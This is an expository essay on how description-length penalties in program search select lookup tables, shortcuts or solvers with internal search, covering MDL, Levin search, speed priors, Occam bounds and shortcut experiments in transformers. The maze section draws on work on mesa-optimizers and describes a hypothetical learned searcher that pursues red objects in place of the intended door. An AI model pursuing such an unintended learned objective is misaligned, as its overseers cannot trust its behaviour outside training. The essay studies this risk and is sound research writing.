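# Description-length penalties in program search and the kinds of solvers they select

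## Description length, program search and three kinds of solver

A program search looks through candidate programs for one that performs a given task. The candidates may be pieces of code that a computer lists one after another, rules that an evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines, or settings of a neural network's weights, which gradient training adjusts in small steps. Usually many candidates do equally well on the cases at hand, so the search needs another criterion to choose between them. A description-length penalty favors the shorter ones by worsening each candidate's score by an amount that grows with the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed language.

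The penalty is a formal version of Occam's razor, and its theory goes back to the 1960s. Researchers still disagree about what it selects. A program can be short because it contains the general method behind the cases. It can also be short because it relies on a coincidence in them that may not hold in the next case. Or it can be short because it stores hardly any answers, only a procedure for finding them when it runs.

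### Programs as strings of bits

A program is a finite string of zeros and ones, and its description length is the number of digits in the string. If 0, 1 and 01 are all programs, a reader who sees 01 cannot tell whether it is one program or two. A prefix-free code avoids this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader working from left to right always knows where each program ends. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code.

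The price is that short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality states how scarce. A prefix-free code with word lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on exists if and only if

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the inequality by treating each codeword as an interval between 0 and 1. A codeword of length l covers the numbers whose binary expansion begins with it, which form an interval of length 2^(−l). The word 10, for instance, covers 1/2 to 3/4. Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given a list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can cut the corresponding intervals off the line from 0 to 1, largest first, and read the codewords from them. The four words above take up 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so there is no room for a fifth.

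A program of k bits or fewer covers at least 2^(−k) of the line, so a language contains at most 2^k such programs, which is about a thousand for k = 10 and a million for k = 20. The slices can also serve as probabilities. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Conversely, an outcome of probability P can have a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a description length as any scoring of predictors that satisfies the Kraft condition. This definition allows crude measures as well as refined ones. For a neural network that stores each parameter in b bits, the simplest measure is b times the number of parameters.

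The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but at most 2^(n−10) programs of n−10 bits or fewer, so at most one string in 1,024 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. The definition fixes complexity only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and it does not account for how long the program runs.

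No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds n. Writing n into that program takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n the whole program would be shorter than n bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. A practical search therefore works with upper bounds. Any program that prints the string gives such a bound, but in general nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. The usual solution is to choose a more limited code in which lengths are easy to calculate. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which develops description-length objectives for transformers (the type of network behind current language models), defines a separate complexity measure for each choice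 of code.

### Charging for the model and for what it misses

Few programs fit their data perfectly, and a penalty on length alone would favour the empty program. The two-part code deals with both problems by describing the data in two stages, first a model M and then whatever the model leaves unexplained in the data D. The total cost is

L(M) + L(D|M).

When the model assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D|M), so data that are probable under the model take few bits and improbable data take many. Minimum description length (MDL) is the rule of picking the model with the smallest total. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives an example with nine available codes. The sender uses log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to name the code that compresses the data best, and then sends the data in that code. With an infinite list of codes, naming the k-th takes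 about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so a code far down the list is chosen only if it compresses the data enough to make up for the extra bits needed to name it.

Minimising this sum is the same as choosing the most probable model under a prior that halves with every bit. If the prior probability of M is 2^(−L(M)), Bayes' rule makes its posterior probability proportional to 2^(−L(M)) × P(D|M), since P(D) is the same for every model. The negative base-2 logarithm of that product is L(M) + L(D|M), so the model with the smallest total has the highest posterior. This equivalence also fixes the weight of the length penalty, because one bit of program counts the same as one bit of unexplained data. Many searches instead multiply the penalty by a weight that the designer tunes.

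Four lines of work led to these ideas. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that produce it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968), translated from a Russian paper of 1965, defined the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and proved that the choice of programming method changes this length by at most a constant. *An information measure for classification* (Wallace and Boulton, 1968) proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements, including the description of the classes. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) turned the same idea into a general method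 for estimating both the structure of a model and its parameters.

Wallace and Boulton's case shows why the first term is necessary. The part of their message that records individual measurements keeps getting shorter as the number of classes rises, so minimizing that part alone would always favor more classes. The first term prevents this by counting the length of the class descriptions. It also limits how precisely a model's parameters should be specified. For a class of n members whose measurements have standard deviation σ, Wallace and Boulton found that the best rounding interval for the class mean is σ√(12/n). Four times as much data halves that interval, which justifies one more bit of precision in the mean.

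Some codes have no term for the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, prequential coding, in which a model predicts each label and then updates on it before predicting the next. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The sender and receiver make identical updates, so the sender never has to transmit the model. The total code length measures how quickly the model learns to predict well, and includes no explicit penalty on the size of the final program.

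### A table against a rule

Suppose a task supplies 100 input-output pairs, with the inputs in a known order and each output 8 bits long. A lookup table, which stores the answer to each case seen, needs 100 × 8 = 800 bits, ignoring the few bits of code that read it. Suppose a 60-bit rule can also calculate all 100 outputs from the inputs. Both reproduce the data exactly, so L(D|M) is zero for each and only their lengths differ. The prior of 2^(−L(M)) therefore favours the rule by 2^740 to 1.

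The rule remains shorter than the table even when it is often wrong. Stating the number of exceptions takes 7 bits, and each exception takes 7 bits to identify the case and 8 to give the right output. With five exceptions, the total is 60 + 7 + 75 = 142 bits, and the table becomes shorter only at the 49th exception. The table is also shorter when there are fewer than eight cases, since seven cases take 56 bits to store and the rule itself takes 60.

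Arbitrary outputs almost never have such a rule. There are 2^800 possible lists of 100 outputs and at most 2^60 programs of 60 bits or fewer, so at most one list in 2^740 has a rule that short. A short rule that fits exactly is therefore strong evidence of some regularity in the cases seen, but a small set of cases may favour the wrong one. Yang and colleagues give the example of recognising strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A program that lists those two fits every training case and can be shorter than one that checks the pattern, but it rejects 000111.

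### Three kinds of solver in a maze

A general solver also works on cases of the task that were not used to select it. A shortcut agrees with the intended rule on the cases used for selection but differs from it on others. Yang and colleagues' formal definition also requires a shortcut to be shorter than the intended rule, which is why a length penalty favors it. The third kind, a solver with internal search, compares candidate outputs or plans by some criterion while it runs.

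In a maze-solving task, the input is a plan of a maze with the starting square marked, and the output is a list of moves that ends at a door. The search has tried its candidates on 100 mazes that happen to share several features. In each, the start is at the bottom left, the door is red and stands in the outer wall at the top right, every inner wall connects to the outer one, and an open corridor runs up the left side and along the top. A new maze has a wall blocking that corridor.

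A lookup table holds 100 lists of moves but has none for this maze. A shortcut such as "go up as far as possible, then right as far as possible" solved all 100 earlier mazes but stops at the new wall in this one. A third program follows the wall on its left until it reaches a door. It reaches the door here too, after some detours into dead ends, but it never compares routes, so it is a general solver without search. A fourth program marks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it marks a door, then reads off the route. This is internal search, and it still finds a route with the corridor blocked.

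The wall follower fails on a harder maze that the searching program can solve. If free-standing walls surround the door, the wall follower circles the outer wall back to its starting point and never reaches the door, while the searching program still finds the route. The wall follower is therefore a general solver if the task includes only mazes with connected walls, but a shortcut if it includes mazes of every sort. The 100 training mazes do not determine which range of mazes the task includes.

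Internal search also doesn't guarantee the right answer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that trains in mazes where all the doors are red, then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent might reliably head for the blue door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. A program that does the latter searches internally but is still a shortcut, because "general solver" and "shortcut" describe what a program does on new cases, while "internal search" describes how it arrives at its output.

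Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, and behaviour alone cannot show whether a program searches. For example, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules, without any search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. When training selects a program that is itself an optimizer, they call that program a mesa-optimizer.

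A program can search internally without having a goal. A routine that approximates the square root of 2 by trying numbers and keeping the closest compares candidates by a criterion, and then it stops. A goal-directed program searches in service of an objective that it represents and pursues across different situations. The maze program that marks squares is closer to the square-root routine, since it tests squares on the plan it receives and does nothing about doors anywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

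### Three rival answers

Classical learning theory and the MDL tradition since Rissanen hold that a length penalty selects programs that generalise, because a short program that fits many cases will most likely fit further cases from the same source. Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that it fails for cases from other sources, where the shortest program that fits the original cases may be a shortcut. They draw on earlier studies of shortcut learning and simplicity bias in neural networks by Robert Geirhos, Harshay Shah and others. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising description length favours mesa-optimizers, because a procedure for finding good moves can take far fewer bits to describe than the moves themselves. They find this more plausible for a search for the shortest source code than for realistic machine learning, where they consider it less clear. More than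 one of these views can hold in the same case. A short program that searched mazes for red squares would support both Yang and colleagues' view and Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis, since it would be a shortcut that works by search. On mazes with red doors, it would also appear to support the classical view.

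## How Levin search and other methods charge for length

Program searches penalize length in different ways, and they can select different programs from the same candidates. The method with the best-developed theory imposes the penalty in computing time. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Leonid Levin considered problems whose answers are quick to check and not much longer than the question. Finding a route through a maze is one example, since anyone can trace a list of moves on the plan and see whether it ends at the exit. Levin stated, without including a proof, that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible up to a constant factor, plus a term that grows as a power of the question's length. This algorithm is now known as Levin search or universal search.

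### Running every program at once

In its ideal form, Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computer's time. These shares add up to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality. No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* describes the procedure in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of at most i bits from the beginning, for at most 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 3, for example, a 1-bit program gets four steps, a 2-bit program two and a 3-bit program one. A checker tests each output, and the search stops at the first one that passes. If none does, the next phase doubles every program's time limit and admits programs one bit longer.

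Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases through phase i take fewer than 2^(i+1) in total, so starting over each time at most doubles the number of steps. A program of l bits that needs t steps, including the check, succeeds in the first phase whose number is at least l + log₂ t. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps, a bound usually shortened to 2^l × t.

A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps has a product of 1,024 × 1,000, or about 1 million, and succeeds in phase 20, where its limit is 1,024 steps. A 20-bit program that needs only 10 steps has a product of about 10 million and succeeds only in phase 24. If both solve the problem, the search returns the 10-bit program, although it is 100 times slower. If the 10-bit program instead needed a million steps, it would not succeed until phase 30 and the search would return the 20-bit program, so Levin search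 does not always return the shortest program that works.

### Kt and the speed prior

The base-2 logarithm of 2^l × t is l + log₂ t. The smallest value of this sum over all programs that print a string x is the string's Kt complexity:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [l(p) + log₂ t(p, x)].

For the two programs in the example, the sums are about 20.0 and 23.3. One extra bit raises the sum as much as doubling the running time does, so a program that runs a million times longer than another has about the same sum if it is 20 bits shorter. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), Levin defined Kt with natural logarithms and stated that trying candidate answers in order of increasing Kt, rather than increasing length, solves any search problem as fast as possible up to a constant factor.

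Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, since one can run the phases until some program prints the string. For a string of n bits, this happens by a phase not far above n, because a program can contain the string and print it.

The same phases yield a prior probability. The prior behind Solomonoff's theory gives a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l), however long it runs. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed an alternative that gives phase i the weight 2^(−i) and, within each phase, adds 2^(−l) for every program that prints x:

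S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−l(p)), where the inner sum covers the programs p that print x in phase i.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that this gives each program a weight of 2^(−2l)/t, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has a smaller weight within each phase. The paper also introduced a variant that counts length once, with a weight of 2^(−l)/t. In the example, the variant favours the 10-bit program by about 10 to 1, while Schmidhuber's prior favours it by about 10,000 to 1.

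Both priors are computable, though not in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues also proved that the priors predict well when the data come from a fast process. On a deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, the number of prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Penalizing running time therefore harms prediction little in such cases, though this does not settle whether the penalty would exclude goal-directed programs.

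### What the optimality claim leaves out

The constant factor in Levin's theorem is roughly 2^l, where l is the length of the best program. Asymptotic analysis can ignore this factor because it does not grow with the size of the problem, but it can make the search too slow to be practical. For a 50-bit program, Schaul and Schmidhuber put the slowdown at about 10^15. A 60-bit program that runs in 1,000 steps would take about 10^21 steps to find, which is more than 36,000 years at a billion steps per second.

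In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 do not even make sense within this universe. Marcus Hutter devised an algorithm that also searches for proofs that candidate programs are correct and fast. It cuts the multiplying factor to less than 5, but Schmidhuber notes that it adds a constant term that may again be huge. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) studied whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

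Levin's guarantee also requires that answers be quick to check. Checking time counts towards a program's running time, so answers that are slow to test take longer to find. Some tasks have no feasible test. *Goedel Machines* gives the example of an agent whose expected reward would take too long to measure by trying out its behaviour.

Even a fast and reliable checker verifies a program only on the cases it is given. If it tests programs on a single maze with a 60-bit solution, Levin search will probably return a program that just prints those 60 bits, because a lookup table is short when there are few cases. Testing on more mazes removes that advantage, but passing the test still does not show that the returned program works on other mazes.

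Schmidhuber describes a case in which a good search finds the wrong rule. In trial n, an agent may open a left box holding 100n Swiss francs or a right box holding 2^n. The left box pays more in each of the first nine trials, so a good searcher should find the policy "open the left box" from them. The policy fails in the tenth trial, when the left box holds 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024, and no check on the first nine trials could have shown that it was a shortcut.

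### Order, score and cap

The term "length penalty" commonly refers to trying short programs first, scoring length against performance, or capping length. Suppose a search for a maze solver has two candidates. One has 10 instructions and solves 90 of 100 mazes, while the other has 40 instructions and solves all 100.

A search that tries short programs first and accepts only a perfect result rejects the 10-instruction program and goes on to the longer one. A search that deducts half a point per instruction from the number of mazes solved selects the shorter program, which scores 85 to the longer one's 80. If the deduction is a tenth of a point, the longer program scores higher, 96 to 89. A cap of 30 instructions rules out the longer program, however many mazes it solves.

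### Trying short programs first

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of code from examples or specifications, often uses smallest-first enumeration. In a language of arithmetic expressions made from x, the digits, addition and multiplication, the only example might be that the input 2 gives the output 4. The enumerator starts with one-symbol expressions and stops at the constant 4, which is a lookup table with one entry. A second example, in which 3 gives 9, rules out every one-symbol expression. Of the three-symbol expressions, only x × x fits both examples. Enumerators often save work by discarding any expression that gives the same outputs on the examples as one they have already kept, such as 2 × x after x + x.

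Smallest-first enumeration ignores running time. This is safe in a language without loops, but in one with loops, a single program that never halts can hold up the entire search. Levin search avoids this with its time limits.

Schaul and Schmidhuber made Levin search practical by giving short codes to a few powerful programs. They tested it on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find values that make a logical formula true or to show that none exist. One 2-bit code ran a slow solver that handles formulas with or without a solution. The codes 01, 001, 0001 and so on ran a solver that is fast on formulas with a solution but never halts on the others, each with a different random seed. On 100 formulas, half of them without a solution, the combination was never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers. The drawback of such a language is that only the programs its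 designer thought of are quick to find.

### Reusing earlier programs

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, reduces the penalty on long programs by building on earlier ones. It works through a sequence of tasks and stores each successful program permanently, so that later programs can call it or edit a copy. For every new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs, which must solve all the tasks so far. A new program that uses an old routine is penalized only for the instructions that call it, however long the routine is. Library learning extends this idea by adding useful routines to the language.

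Schmidhuber tested OOPS on a sequence of 60 tasks. The first 30 were to produce strings of k ones followed by k twos, with k rising to 30, and took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. OOPS solved these within a few more days, up to 30 disks, for which the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. By reusing its earlier solver, it found a program opening that changed the probabilities of the instructions after it, which sped up the search about a thousandfold. In both halves of the experiment, the search found a single program that worked for every problem size. However, the order of the tasks helped, and OOPS cannot invent a helpful sequence when given only one hard task.

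### Length as negative log-probability

OOPS calculates description length from probabilities instead of counting bits of code. It gives each instruction a probability that depends on the instructions before it, and multiplies these to get the program's probability P. The description length is −log₂ P, and the search bound changes from 2^l × t to t/P. If the grammar requires an opening bracket after "while", the bracket has probability 1 and adds nothing to the description length. A program of 50 instructions with a probability of 0.9 each is therefore shorter by this measure (7.6 bits) than a program of five instructions with a probability of 0.1 each (16.6 bits).

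A trained model can supply the probabilities. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced LevinTS, a version of Levin search for planning problems. A policy, which is a probability distribution over sequences of actions, guides the search. The probability it assigns to the sequences that reach the goal determines an upper limit on the search time.

Language models can fill the same role in program synthesis. In the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. A language model can write many candidate programs for that rule, and a checker keeps those that reproduce the pairs. A program to which the model gives probability P turns up about once every 1/P samples, so the expected number of samples again doubles with every bit of −log₂ P. This effective length depends on the model's training, so a familiar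 shortcut can take fewer samples to find than an unfamiliar general rule with fewer symbols.

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Neural Theorizer (NEO), which searches in a similar way with a much smaller model. NEO takes pairs of observations, such as an object on a grid before and after it moves, and explains each pair with a program made of learned operations. One network proposes the next operation and another carries it out. In an arithmetic test, NEO was trained on chains of one to three multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7, then tested on chains of four to six. For instance, it had to find the six factors that turn 73 into 273,750.

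When NEO took the network's top-ranked option at every step, its programs gave the right answer on a new number in about 2% of cases. When it sampled 1,024 programs and chose the most frequent among those that fitted the example, the answer was right in about 70% of cases, with two-thirds of the possible short chains included in training. The network had evidently learned the operations but often did not rank the right combination first.

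### Scoring length against fit

In genetic programming, the evolutionary form of program search, programs tend to grow over the generations without a matching improvement in performance, a problem called bloat. A common explanation is that code with no effect protects a program, since a random change to that code does no harm. Parsimony pressure counters bloat by subtracting c times a program's length from its score. If c is too small, the programs keep growing, and if it is too large, the population can collapse into tiny programs that do almost nothing. Some systems avoid choosing c by comparing lengths only when two programs perform equally well.

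Correa, Griffiths and Daw, in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, show how the weight on reward changes the kind of program that scores best. They searched for strategies in a game with two slot machines of unknown payout rates and 20 plays. Each strategy's score was β times its expected reward plus the logarithm of its prior probability, which falls as the program gets longer. A low β favours simple strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice that has just paid out and switches after a loss. Raising β favours longer, more effective strategies, such as one that keeps a running tally of the evidence for each machine. The best strategy therefore depends on the choice of β, whereas a true two-part code leaves no such weight to choose.

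NEO's length penalty multiplies where parsimony pressure subtracts. After each step k of a program, NEO measures the remaining error, and it selects the k with the smallest value of

λ^k × error.

With λ at 1.2, an extra step is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than a sixth. A λ of 1 removes the penalty, and a lower value favours longer programs. Baek and colleagues define λ as greater than 1, but in their grid experiment NEO did much better at 0.8 than at 1.2. The training data showed three of the four single moves only inside longer combinations. At 1.2, NEO's learned operations could reproduce only 21% of the single moves, and its programs carried over to new starting positions in 16% of tests with unfamiliar combinations. At 0.8, the figures were 100% and 96%.

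The penalty failed because it counted the steps in a program but not the information needed to describe the operations. NEO could therefore shorten its programs by learning "right, then down" as a single operation. Such an operation is much like a lookup-table entry, since it stores a combination from the training data and is of little use for building others. A two-part code would have counted the description length of the operations as well as that of the programs that use them.

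### Capping length

A cap excludes every program above a certain size and treats the rest equally. If a designer lowers the cap until only one successful program remains, that program is the shortest solution, but a high cap may not affect which program the search selects. Genetic programming systems often cap program size or depth as well as applying parsimony pressure.

NEO has a cap on program length as well as its λ. In the grid experiment, Baek and colleagues allowed at most four steps during training, when the true programs had up to three. They raised the limit to ten for tests on programs of up to eight steps. With λ at 0.8 or 1, the formula no longer penalised length, yet the average program during training was about as long as the true one. NEO's success at those settings therefore supports learning reusable operations under a cap, but not penalising each step.

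## The case that short programs generalise

A language contains at most 2^60 programs of 60 bits or fewer, and most of them give wrong answers on any particular task. If one of them gives the right answer in a thousand cases, luck is a poor explanation, because there were too few candidates for any to be that lucky. Learning theorists have formalised this argument in a theorem often called the Occam bound, which limits how often a program of a given length can fail on new cases.

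### The Occam bound

Suppose that a program of L bits gives the correct answer in all n cases of a sample, and that the cases are independent draws from a single source. Choose a small probability δ for the risk of an unrepresentative sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits the whole sample has an error rate on new cases from that source of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

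Yang and colleagues include the standard proof, which starts with a single program whose true error rate is p. The program gets each case right with probability 1 − p, so it fits all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np).

Each program then gets its own error threshold, ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is higher for longer programs. A program whose error rate exceeds its threshold fits the sample with probability at most e^(−nε). Substituting the formula for ε turns this bound into δ × 2^(−L).

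The probability that at least one such program fits the sample is at most the sum of these probabilities over all programs, δ × Σ 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−L) is at most 1, so the total is at most δ.

For a 60-bit program and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 60 × 0.693 + 4.605, or about 46.2. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5% or less therefore takes 46.2/0.05, or about 924 samples. Each extra bit of program adds about 14 samples. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only about 184 samples.

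With few samples, the guarantee is weak. The 60-bit rule that fitted 100 cases beat the lookup table by 2^740 to 1 under the length prior, yet the bound limits the rule's error rate only to 46%. The table takes at least 800 bits, so its bound is above 5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. More cases would not make this bound useful, because the table grows with the sample. Even a table with one-bit answers would have a bound above ln 2, or 69%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing.

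A similar bound covers programs that make some mistakes on the sample. Their error rate on new cases exceeds their error rate on the sample by at most the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n). For a 60-bit program, keeping this margin to five percentage points takes about 9,240 examples, ten times as many as for a perfect fit.

The guarantee depends on the length of the selected program, not on how the search found it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about a related family of bounds. A length penalty helps by steering the search towards programs with good guarantees. If the true rule takes k bits, the shortest program that fits the sample takes at most k bits, so the bound for k bits applies to that program even if it differs from the true rule.

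### Any code, if fixed in advance

The proof uses only one property of length, the Kraft inequality. A designer could assign the codewords to programs at random before seeing any data, and the theorem would still hold, but then probably no program with a short code would fit the sample. The bound therefore shows that if few programs have codes as short as a given program's, a good fit by that program is strong evidence that it will generalise. It doesn't show that the world favours simple rules, and it is useful only if the reference language gives a short code to some program that fits.

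The designer must fix the code before seeing the sample. Otherwise, they could store all 100 answers in a table, invent a language in which the codeword 0 stands for that table, and claim a description length of one bit. The formula would give an error rate of about 5%, but the table would still fail on new cases.

A code fixed in advance can contain a lot of knowledge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies this idea to language models that grade the answers of other models. It uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the Occam bound from single programs to probability distributions over programs. The decoder includes the whole pretrained model, whose weights do not depend on the sample used to calculate the bound. The description length therefore covers only the adaptor, a compressed set of weights trained for the grading task.

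Moving to a more general language has a limited effect on the sample size the bound requires. If every program becomes at most twice as long, the 60-bit program takes at most 120 bits, and the required sample rises from 924 to at most about 1,756. Yang and colleagues stress, however, that the two languages may select different programs. Both programs can have good guarantees for the original source and still disagree on cases from other sources.

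### Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors

The Occam bound assumes independent cases, but Solomonoff proved a bound for sequences in which each digit may depend on all the earlier ones. His predictor combines many programs instead of selecting one. It gives every program of l bits the weight 2^(−l), drops those whose output contradicts the digits seen so far, and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest.

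Suppose some program of K bits prints the whole sequence. This program is never eliminated, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−K). That total is also at most the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the correct digits so far, so the negative base-2 logarithms of those probabilities add up to at most K. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability below one half, it adds more than 1 to this sum, so this can happen at most K times. If the program is 60 bits long, the predictor makes at most 60 such errors, however long the sequence runs.

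*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the result in terms of the probability given to wrong digits:

Σₜ (1 − M(xₜ | earlier digits)) ≤ K ln 2,

where M is the predictor's probability for the digit that actually comes next. For K = 60, the sum is at most 41.6.

Solomonoff's more general result covers random sequences from any computable source μ. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives it as a limit on the expected squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, summed over all predictions:

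Σₜ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. If that program is 60 bits long, the limit is 20.8, so the predictor's probability is off by more than 0.1 at most about 2,080 times on average.

As with the Occam bound, the argument also works for other priors. According to *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the general limit is the natural logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true source. Description length affects this limit only by setting w.

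The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. In Schmidhuber's example with two boxes of Swiss francs, where the better box changes at the tenth trial, a predictor of this kind could still be wrong at that trial. After that trial, it would drop the programs that had predicted wrongly. A program that a search selects once and then uses is not corrected in this way.

Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable, and its prior depends on the reference language. The usual replies are that computable approximations exist and that priors from different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

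### New cases from another source

The Occam bound gives no guarantee once the source of cases changes. Yang and colleagues studied such a change using arithmetic expressions calculated modulo 10. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) gives 7. They trained two kinds of model on the same worked solutions, using the same six-layer transformer architecture. At each step, a chain-of-thought model reads all the working so far, while a recursive model reads only the subproblem it is solving.

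The chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Its guarantee for cases from the original source is therefore weaker by little more than a constant factor. In the experiments, the recursive model learned from fewer examples, but with enough data the chain-of-thought model also became nearly perfect on new expressions from that source.

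Yang and colleagues trained the recursive model and the chain-of-thought model on solutions of up to 595 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Both were at least 99.6% accurate up to that length, but the recursive model was much more accurate on longer solutions. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the limit, it got 99.3% right and the chain-of-thought model got 24.5%. At three to five times the limit, the figures were 92.4% and 10.1%, where guessing a digit would achieve about 10%.

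To see which rules the chain-of-thought model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted six kinds of signal that matched the answer in training but not in the final test. One was an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer during training. The model was at least 99.7% accurate on cases like those in training. On the final test, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the answer the signal indicated in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model had no access to the signals and was right in at least 86% of cases.

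The paper also proves that a sufficiently short rule must fail in this way. Suppose a rule that reads all the working fits the training data and is shorter than every rule that fits while reading only the current subproblem. Then it must give a wrong answer to some subproblem from training when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, it could itself serve as a rule for isolated subproblems, so it could not be shorter than every such rule.

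This theorem makes no assumption about how a search finds the rule. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues used gradient training without an explicit length penalty and did not measure the length of the learned rules. The results therefore show that a model can perform near-perfectly on the original source while relying on a shortcut, but they do not show that the shortcut was selected because it was short.

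### Which kind of compression carries a guarantee

A neural network with millions of weights is a long program if they are all written out in full, yet such networks often generalise. The Occam bound can explain this only if someone finds a short code for the trained network. *Requential Coding* (2026) does so for language models, using a form of compression in which models generate their own training data. Among models trained on 2 billion tokens, the larger ones had stronger guarantees. Compressed length rose more slowly than the number of parameters, and the larger models also fitted the data better.

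Researchers also use "compression" for other properties of a network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a short code for the weights with two alternatives. One is compression of the representation, which measures how much a network's internal activity retains about its inputs. The other comes from prequential coding, which scores a network's predictions as it learns.

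A network can memorise the labels of its training inputs and still count as compressed by the classical measure, so compressing the representation does not by itself guarantee generalisation. A corrected measure adds a term for how much the encoder, which produces the representation, depends on the training data. Yang, Shi and colleagues show that this term cannot exceed the average length of a code for the weights, so a short code keeps it small.

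Regret, a quantity from prequential coding, is the total code length of the labels during training minus their code length under the final network. If the labels take 20,000 bits while the network is learning and 500 bits once it has finished, the regret is 19,500 bits. On average, regret is provably at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights, assuming that the network fits its training labels well without its weights almost identifying those labels. This description length is shorter for weights that the training procedure often produces from the same inputs.

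They then derive a limit on test errors from the regret, but it is too loose to exclude any result. Their code must specify which of the m + n examples formed the training set, and there are C(m+n, m) possible choices. If a network is right on m examples and wrong on the other n, a random split puts all its errors in the test set with probability exactly 1/C(m+n, m). The code length added to specify the split loosens the bound enough to allow for an event that improbable, so the bound never rules out the network failing on every test example.

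Regret did much better as an empirical measure. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training performance, whether they measured performance by loss or by errors. An estimate of the information that the weights held about the training data had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08. However, some correlation between regret and the gap is to be expected, because prequential coding scores each batch before the network trains on it, so regret already includes performance on unseen examples. Of the three kinds of compression, only a short code for the weights has so far given a useful guarantee.

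### Searching for short networks

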